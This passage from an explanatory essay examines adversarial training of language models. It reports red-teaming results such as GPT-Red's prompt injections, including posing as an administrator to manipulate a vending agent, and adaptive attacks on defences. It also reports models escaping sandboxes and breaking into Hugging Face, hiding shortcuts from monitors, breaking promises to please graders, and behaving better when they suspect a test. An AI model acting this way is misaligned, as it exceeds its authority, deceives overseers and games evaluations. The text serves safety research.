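Liu and colleagues also prove that their game has a safe outcome under ideal conditions. A judge gives each answer a score r between −1 and 1, with a negative score for an unsafe answer. The attacker chooses a prompt x to make the score low, and the defender chooses an answer y to make it high:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

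They assume that a plain refusal always scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, as in the theorem about PAIRED, the defender's average score can't be negative, because if it were, the defender could do better by refusing everything. If the defender's answers to some prompt had a negative average score, the attacker could push the overall average below 0 by sending that prompt every time, so the players would not be at equilibrium. The defender's average score is therefore at least 0 on every prompt.

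The theorem covers every prompt the attacker could send, including those it never tried in training. But real training may not reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and if the attacker never finds a successful prompt, the defender has no incentive to change. "Safe" means only that the judge doesn't give a negative score, and a defender that refuses everything would satisfy the theorem.

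To keep the defender from refusing everything, Liu and colleagues made half of their 26,000 starting prompts harmless. The attacker rewrites the harmless prompts to look suspicious and gains points if the defender refuses them. The same attacker therefore searches for both harmful answers and needless refusals. Two separate adversaries could do the same if one of them looked for regret on harmless requests.

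This worked fairly well. On one difficult set of disguised harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model originally gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Training against a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. The model still answered about 96% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. In the same paper's comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then answered only 0.4% of such harmless requests, down from 92.4%. After self-play, it answered about 95% of them.

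The judge remains a weak point in these games. If it misclassifies a harmful answer, the attacker earns nothing for finding it and the defender has no reason to stop giving it. Tan and colleagues therefore train the judge as well, using the attacks and answers from the game, with labels decided by a vote among several other models. The defender earns −1 for an answer the judge classifies as harmful, 0 for a simple refusal and 1 for a safe answer that offers useful guidance. Over ten rounds, the rate of successful attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. The model's scores on general reasoning tests hardly changed.

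The judge's accuracy also rose during training. But the researchers measured it only on examples where two labelling methods agreed, which probably left out many of the hardest cases, where an attacker would have the most to gain.

### GPT-Red's results and their test conditions

OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much computation as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. After that training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

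The table gives the main results for GPT-5.6. Some tests measure the share of attacks that succeed, and others the share that the model resists.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat of a 2025 public competition in indirect injection | GPT-Red, with trial queries to the model | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeed |
| Attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | Mostly GPT-Red's stronger attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task | The model resists between 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
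| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | An earlier attacker that specialized in them | The model resists 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| The human attacks from the 2025 competition | Human testers | None succeeds, after correction of one grading error |

The second row is the hardest test of whether the training generalizes. OpenAI ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and left out agentic coding entirely. Performance improved on all of these during training, so GPT-5.6 had learned something that worked beyond its training examples. On the hardest sets, though, nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. (Mistakes in the grading account for some of the failures, since they can keep any model from a perfect score.)

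The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% was measured on a class of attack that OpenAI's own attackers had discovered. The planted text in these attacks resembles the defender's private reasoning, and the defender mistakes it for its own. GPT-5.1 had learned to rank instructions by their source, but hadn't trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The jump is good evidence that training can remove a failure once the adversary has found it, but much weaker evidence about classes of attack that nobody has found.

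The figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts in a simulated exercise, not the chance that a real company will suffer a breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the three versions of the model. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 54% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The test also left out the additional safeguards that surround OpenAI's models in real use, so it makes attacks look easier than they are.

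The comparison with older models probably favours GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, including some in the comparison, but never against the finished GPT-5.6. It could still adapt its attacks by querying GPT-5.6 during the test, but a fairer comparison would also include an attacker trained against that model.

### Comparing GPT-Red with human attackers

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In the repeated competition, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, even though the scenarios and goals differed from those in its training. Much of the advantage came from being able to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the defender.

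OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a real agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item to sell far below its cost, and cancel another customer's order. It did this mainly by posing as a trusted administrator.

Wallace and colleagues warn, however, that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. They also say it has had less training on images, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks. Its excellent results on direct and indirect injections may therefore not carry over to those areas. OpenAI still uses people for this reason. For GPT-5.6, it combined expert human testers and outside groups with more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for jailbreaks.

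### Training on email and testing on a calendar

Google's work on Gemini shows in more detail what happens when an attack comes through an unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues generated thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations. For each one, they produced a response that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added reinforcement learning. The training attacks came through email and other tools, but never through the calendar tool.

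The researchers tested the model with three attack methods that could adapt to it. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search builds strings of random-looking text. In each case, the attacker wanted the agent to leak a passport number. The table shows the highest success rates against Gemini 2.0, which lacked this training, and Gemini 2.5.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
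|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but the differences between tools matter more. TAP's success rate fell by about half through email but only slightly through the calendar. If Gemini had learned a general rule about instructions in untrusted text, the choice of tool shouldn't have mattered so much. Yet Beam Search failed completely on the calendar, so what the model learned about strange-looking text did carry over. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability offset some of the benefit of training against attacks in ordinary language.

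Their first test had made Gemini 2.5 look far more robust than it was. It used 1,799 prompts containing attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18% for Gemini 2.5. The prompts were spread over five tools that were absent from the training, but testing on unfamiliar tools did not make up for using a fixed set of old attacks.

The researchers then added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, and this helped more than the training had. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for example with their doctor. Shi and colleagues conclude that training should be one of several layers of defence. They argue that nobody can list all possible attacks, but that several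 layers together can make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect. A highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash had cost less than $10 to develop.

### Attackers who study the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers let automated attackers and people study each defence and revise their attacks, without a tight limit on computation, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them.

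Three of the 12 defences trained a model on known attacks. Attacks from a standard set of injections succeeded against one of these defences 2% of the time, and the adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. Another failed in every case the team tested. The researchers compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. They write that only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covers.

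GPT-Red meets the first part of that standard because it adapts to its defenders throughout training. GPT-5.6 itself trained on attacks that the finished GPT-Red generated. The second part still limits GPT-Red, because an attacker can look elsewhere.

People are especially good at finding attacks that automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the best efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better. But a popular product also faces hundreds of attackers, and only one of them has to succeed. These results predate GPT-Red, which may have narrowed the gap.

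The paper also recommends checking the automated judges. Judges are neural networks too, and an attacker can learn to fool them instead of breaking the defence. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### More recent figures

OpenAI continued the same approach with its next flagship model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), robustness to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the average success rate of an attack fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Over 20 independent attempts at these rates, the chance of at least one success would fall from about 54% to about 4%. Robustness to direct injections reached 99.99%.

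These injection tests still use GPT-Red's attacks, and Astra trained on attacks from the same line of models. For jailbreaks, OpenAI separated the training and test attacks more carefully. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapted over several turns and differed considerably from those in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these too, which is stronger evidence that its robustness extended beyond the training attacks.

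Comparisons between companies are much harder. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.5% with them. The eightfold difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure their relative vulnerability, because the companies used different attackers, tasks and settings. An outside test avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

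### The threat model as a specification

In the agent environments, GPT-Red can do roughly what the writer of a malicious web page could do. It may edit one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, but not privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. These limits exclude attacks that no outsider could carry out, but they also exclude other failures.

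| Possible failure | Can GPT-Red create the situation? | Would it earn a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A web page persuades the agent to leak private data | Yes | Yes, if leaking data is the assigned goal |
| An email and a web page each contain half of an attack | No, because it can edit only one tool response | No |
| Somebody has altered the user's standing instructions | No, because that file is privileged | No |
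| The agent exceeds its authority to finish a task, with no attack present | The ordinary task may be enough | No, because nobody's planted goal succeeds |

Training may still help with the second failure, because an agent that has learned to distrust instructions in emails and web pages might ignore both halves of the attack. The third failure is harder to fix, because the agent is supposed to follow its user's standing instructions, and training teaches it to trust them more than it trusts a web page.

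The last failure differs from the others because the scoring doesn't count it. The first of the four conditions for removing a failure may well hold, since a difficult task can lead an agent to exceed its authority without any help from an attacker. But GPT-Red gets no reward for this failure, and the defender may even get one if it finishes the task in a way that the checker accepts. Shi and colleagues distinguish between safety and security. For a battery, safety concerns how often it catches fire in normal use, and security concerns how easily an enemy can set it on fire. Injection training improves security, but an agent that resists every attack may still exceed its authority in normal use.

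In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also taking part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the same two models.

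Sol withstood more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections and 99.95% of its direct ones, but no human had directed the intrusion, so Sol had no outsider's attack to resist. The intrusion shows that resisting injections and staying within one's authority are different abilities. It doesn't show how the public version would have acted, because the models in the cybersecurity test were running with reduced safeguards.

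After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that tests for the second one directly. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card also describes outside evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software.

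## Does adversarial training correct a model's goals or only its behaviour under test?

In the evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target. A perfect score like this has two possible explanations. Under the goal hypothesis, training on the failures an adversary found gave the model the intended goal, so it also stays within its authority in untested situations. Under the test hypothesis, training taught the model to behave well in situations like the adversary's scenarios, and its behaviour elsewhere may be no better than before.

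### How a model can pass without the intended goal

Suppose a mouse is trained in mazes with cheese in the corner, but an adversary moves the cheese in some of them, and every maze it changes smells of fresh paint. Training could produce a mouse that always goes to the cheese, or one that goes to the cheese when it smells paint and to the corner otherwise. Both mice have zero regret in every training maze, so regret doesn't favour the first. The minimax regret result on goals would rule out the second mouse only if Θ included a maze with the cheese away from the corner and no smell of paint.

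Adversarial scenarios for language models are often recognisable as tests too. The adversary is rewarded for causing failures and usually not for realism, so it may leave an unguarded password next to a task that is impossible without it. Designers also can't run the most dangerous tests in the real world, so they have to simulate companies, colleagues and bank accounts, and a capable model may notice missing details.

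Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. The test hypothesis doesn't require it, because a network can associate a style of prompt with careful behaviour without reasoning about tests. But a model that does reason about tests can also recognise kinds of test that were absent from its training. Its good behaviour then extends to new evaluations, and good behaviour in new evaluations is the usual evidence for the goal hypothesis.

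### Anti-scheming training

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). A model is scheming if it secretly pursues a goal its developers don't want. The researchers measured covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave OpenAI's o3 written principles against such actions and trained it to reason about them before acting.

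They then tested the model on 26 evaluations that differed from its training and contained more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a hidden goal into a model. The anti-scheming training then largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, though further red-teaming still found misbehaviour.

A 30-fold reduction on unfamiliar tasks would normally be strong evidence for the goal hypothesis, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of alignment. By removing or altering such passages, the researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common. They concluded that awareness might explain part of the reduction, but they could not tell how much.

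Awareness of graders during training may also weaken what the training teaches. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefits of anti-scheming training carried over to new situations significantly less well if the model had shown more awareness of its graders while it was learning. The test hypothesis would predict this, because a model that attributes its reward to a grader's presence learns less about what to do without one.

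### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's recent models raise the same question. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

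Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is less likely than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

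But the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. To see how much this matters, let q be the share of test cases that a model takes for tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

$$r = q\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{real}},$$

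where r_test is the rate in cases the model takes for tests and r_real is the rate in cases it takes for real. If suspicion makes no difference, both equal the measured rate of 3.1%. If the model misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, and q is 96%, then r_real is 3.1% divided by 4%, or about 78%. The measured rate is compatible with either.

This calculation combines two different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. The true figure is probably far below 78%. But when a model suspects nearly every test, its average score is very weak evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing.

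Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal states connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

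It isn't obvious which way awareness of being tested skews the results. A model that believes a network is simulated might break into a machine it would otherwise leave alone, so awareness could make its behaviour look worse in a test than in real use. Weak evidence also suggests that awareness isn't the main reason for the improvement. Opus 5.5 showed less awareness than Mythos 5.2 but used outside credentials or files about as rarely, in 3.3% of scenarios.

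### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Training can also make good behaviour depend on cues that have nothing to do with tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned bad behaviour and then appeared to lose it. They started from emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may also lie or give dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations. One proposed remedy is to mix harmless data into the fine-tuning data.

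In their simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, and it was as accurate as the original model on a test of truthfulness. The researchers then rewrote the same questions to be about the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

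Insecure code left a stronger effect. The researchers mixed it with helpful, harmless conversations and asked the models the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

| Model | Plain question, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
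| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that the harmless data had solved the problem. The order of training didn't matter much either. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

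Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model need not learn to be a bad assistant in general. This prevented misalignment on the standard tests, but prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs and including written reasoning each reduced this effect, but neither removed it.

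None of these experiments used an adversary. The extra training consisted of harmless examples, whereas adversarial training would have trained the models on their own failures. An adversary that could change the format of a question might well have found the Python cue, and training on that cue might have helped. The triggers here, such as fish, arose unintentionally from ordinary differences between good and bad data, whereas researchers in the Sleeper Agents experiment chose and planted the trigger. A large model's training set contains far more such differences than anyone could list, so its developers may not know which cues to give the adversary.

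### When the penalty reaches only what the model admits

A model's written reasoning is one of the few places that may show whether adversarial training changed its goals or only its behaviour under test. If a model writes "this is probably a test, so I should be careful", its developers have useful evidence. Training on the reasoning can destroy that evidence, as Google found in October 2026.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop does not show that the model took fewer shortcuts overall. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

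This run did not meet the third of the four conditions for removing a failure, which is that the scoring must count the failure. The scoring penalized shortcuts that the model admitted taking, so the model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

The same thing can happen when the penalty falls on actions. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, puts what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which the designers delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, the deletion could also remove cheating that the monitors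 had missed. If this works in larger models, an imperfect detector would be less dangerous, because the model would no longer gain by evading it.

### Why more variety may favour reward-seeking

Designers could correct the paint-smelling mouse by painting fewer of the mazes, or all of them. More generally, they can add environments until no local cue predicts the reward. This should remove habits that work only in particular environments, but it might favour reward-seeking, which means acting on a belief about what the grader will reward rather than on what users or developers want. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns a high reward in every environment, however many the designers add.

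*Physics of RL*, an essay by one of the anti-scheming researchers, uses a toy model to ask when this strategy would win. In each environment, every attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let p be the share that does, a the average reward of those attempts, and b the average reward of the others. The essay compares its equations with replicator dynamics, the standard mathematics of competing types in a population. With time in suitable units, the simplest version is

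$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(a-b).$$

Reward-seeking spreads while a is larger than b and stops spreading when they are equal. The toy model then adds three features:

- Both kinds of attempt improve with practice, and the more common kind gets more practice. Either kind can eventually reach a perfect score.
- Improvement in one environment carries over to others, more so when the environments are similar. The same is true of the tendency to reason about reward.
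- Getting better at a task without reasoning about reward doesn't help attempts that do reason about it. The essay calls this unrealistic.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over task-specific habits if it starts with a higher score and spreads before they catch up, or if it starts with the same score and improves faster. Otherwise, training may end with a model that earns a perfect score without ever reasoning about reward.

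Adding environments changes the outcome because reward-seeking can spread from one to another. Suppose that in one environment, 1 attempt in 1,000 includes reward-seeking at the start, and these attempts score 0.2 higher than the rest until time 20, when the task-specific habits catch up. The equation gives a final share of about 5% of attempts. If there are 11 such environments, and each change in one has a tenth of its effect in each of the other ten, reward-seeking grows twice as fast. If the task-specific habits don't transfer and still need until time 20 to catch up, the final share is about 75%.

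In the essay's calculations, a model that starts with less reward-seeking needs more environments before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary between models where it dominates and models where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial reward-seeking and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with environments of unequal difficulty and similarity showed the same trend, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the task-specific skills.

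The argument depends mostly on that last condition, which nobody has measured in a large training run. One reply to the essay says that thinking about reward may help a model discover good strategies, but a more specific drive could make the best strategy easier to notice. Another says the essay's model should account for what it takes to develop each skill. The essay warns against taking the details seriously and suggests creating small language models in which researchers can set the score gap and measure the transfer.

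### Measuring how training selects a trait

Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to replace such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces it as a formal description of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it on different training pipelines and models. It predicts that, with fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

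If a fixed budget of 10,000 attempts is split evenly among environments, the model can practise a habit specific to one environment up to 1,000 times when there are ten environments, but only up to ten times when there are 1,000. It can practise a general strategy in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Let z be the amount of a trait in an attempt and w the weight that training gives that attempt. The change in the average trait is

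$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance term measures selection, which makes a trait more common if attempts that have it get more weight. The transmission term measures changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next. Suppose 20% of attempts include reasoning about the grader and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 75%. If weight is proportional to success and transmission is zero, the share of attempts that include this reasoning rises from 20% to about 23% in one round.

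The researchers tested the equation by training a language model on school mathematics problems and tracking features of its internal activations. In one test, they trained the model for 20 steps and prevented transmission, so any change had to come from selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, though the size and course of the change varied. The equation accurately accounted for the changes in the features.

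Selection also explains why reward-seeking could survive adversarial training. To make it less common, the adversary has to find situations where attempts in which the model reasons about the grader score lower than attempts in which it pursues the intended goal. If the grader rewards only intended behaviour and the model can tell what the grader rewards, both kinds of attempt succeed equally often. The covariance between reward-seeking and reward is then zero, so selection has no effect on how common reward-seeking is. A reward-seeker that misjudges the grader loses reward, but the correction may only improve its judgement. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) similarly distinguishes training that changes which motivation a model acts on from training that makes it more skilful at acting on each one.

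### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Højmark and colleagues found a way to distinguish a model that serves the grader from one that serves the developers. The two behave the same when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the model believe that the grader would reward something else. They fine-tuned it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

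A typical measurement went as follows:

1. One copy of the model trained on documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write some Python code, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A second copy trained on documents with these preferences exchanged.
3. Both copies wrote code for the same tasks. If the first used comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap in favour of the grader was 50 percentage points.

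The second authority is essential because in early experiments with only one authority, models often inferred that users would like whatever the grader liked, so following the grader could be a way to serve users.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to incomplete training. The average gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original.

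They then measured four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three points of coding style and every pair of four authorities, including a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the o3 run, while gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

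The same method worked on honesty. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its work only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

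The late checkpoint kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might have called the model honest, although in that condition it was acting against what the documents described as the leadership's wishes. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

These are the most direct measurements of reward-seeking in a frontier model. They show that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't test whether adversarial training, or any other later safety training, would remove that dependence. The researchers examined several other explanations for why the documents affected the late checkpoint more, including that it was better at remembering or using them, and found none adequate.

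The effect may not be general. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The two training runs could differ in length, tasks or graders, and the replication was a course project. Still, the result rules out the claim that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always makes a model seek reward.

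According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a model from the same family mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Earlier training on example answers had also raised the rate, and training on preferred answers had then lowered it sharply. Awareness of tests and reward-seeking can apparently develop separately, so measuring one doesn't replace measuring the other.

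One commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* also doubts that o3 cares about reward as such. The commenter suggests that, in certain coding contexts, o3 wants to solve the task and would not take control of its own reward if it could, but still sees evidence that reinforcement learning could turn sufficiently capable models into at least partial fitness-seekers, a broader category that includes reward-seekers. Whether a model wants reward or wants to solve the task matters less for adversarial training than it seems, because either kind of model would break a promise in order to pass the unit tests.

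### The case for the goal hypothesis

Unlike a model with the intended goal, a model that behaves well only under test needs a way to recognise tests and a separate policy for everything else. If the adversary's scenarios vary widely and resemble real use, tests become hard to recognise, and each time the model mistakes one for real use, it exposes its bad behaviour to training. At some point the intended goal may be the simplest goal that fits everything the model has experienced.

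Using an adversary instead of random testing strengthens this argument. Suppose a model treats 1% of scenarios as real and misbehaves in half of those, but in no others. Random testing finds a failure in one scenario out of 200. An adversary rewarded for finding failures will learn to produce scenarios that the model treats as real, even if realism isn't rewarded directly. But training on these failures may make the model better at recognizing tests, as it sometimes did in the Sleeper Agents experiment. Once the adversary can't produce any scenario that the model treats as real, it will find no more failures.

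There is also direct evidence that good behaviour can spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. Their model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure.

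Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with their own data. The trained model improved on unfamiliar domains and better resisted prompts that assigned it a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because the synthetic data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

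These results make it unlikely that training a model on discovered failures only teaches it to handle those particular cases. They are weaker evidence about the model's goals, because tests of good behaviour are usually recognisable as tests, and a reward-seeking model would also do well on them.

Simplicity doesn't clearly favour the intended goal over reward-seeking either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary intermediate reasoning. But the toy model in *Physics of RL* compares reward-seeking only with task-specific habits. A general desire to do what the user intends would also transfer across environments, and the same mathematics could favour it over reward-seeking if it started out more common and scored as well. This requires an accurate grader, because reward-seeking gains an advantage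 wherever the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

The model's motivations before adversarial training may therefore matter a good deal. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that training can evaluate only the motivations a model tries. If nearly all of a model's attempts already come from a wish to help the user, training has few chances to reinforce reward-seeking. Brown and Young's maze agents continued to value features of their first target after training on a second, which also suggests that early goals can last. It would help to instil the intended goal before reinforcement learning has made the model familiar with its graders.

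### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

A model would score well on the usual tests whether adversarial training had corrected its goals or only its behaviour under test, so more of those tests won't show which happened. An informative experiment changes something that would affect the results in only one of these cases.

| Experiment | Prediction of the goal hypothesis | Prediction of the test hypothesis |
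|---|---|---|
| Change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards | Behaviour hardly changes | Behaviour follows the grader |
| Suppress the model's internal recognition of tests | Misbehaviour stays rare | Misbehaviour becomes more common |
| Add cues from the settings where the model used to misbehave | Misbehaviour stays rare | Misbehaviour returns |
| Compare the rate in tests with the rate in real use, for similar tasks | The rates are similar | The rate is higher in real use |

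The first experiment would be most useful if run on one model before and after adversarial training. If training corrects goals, the gap in favour of the grader should shrink. If the gap stays the same while test scores improve, the model has probably become better at predicting its grader.

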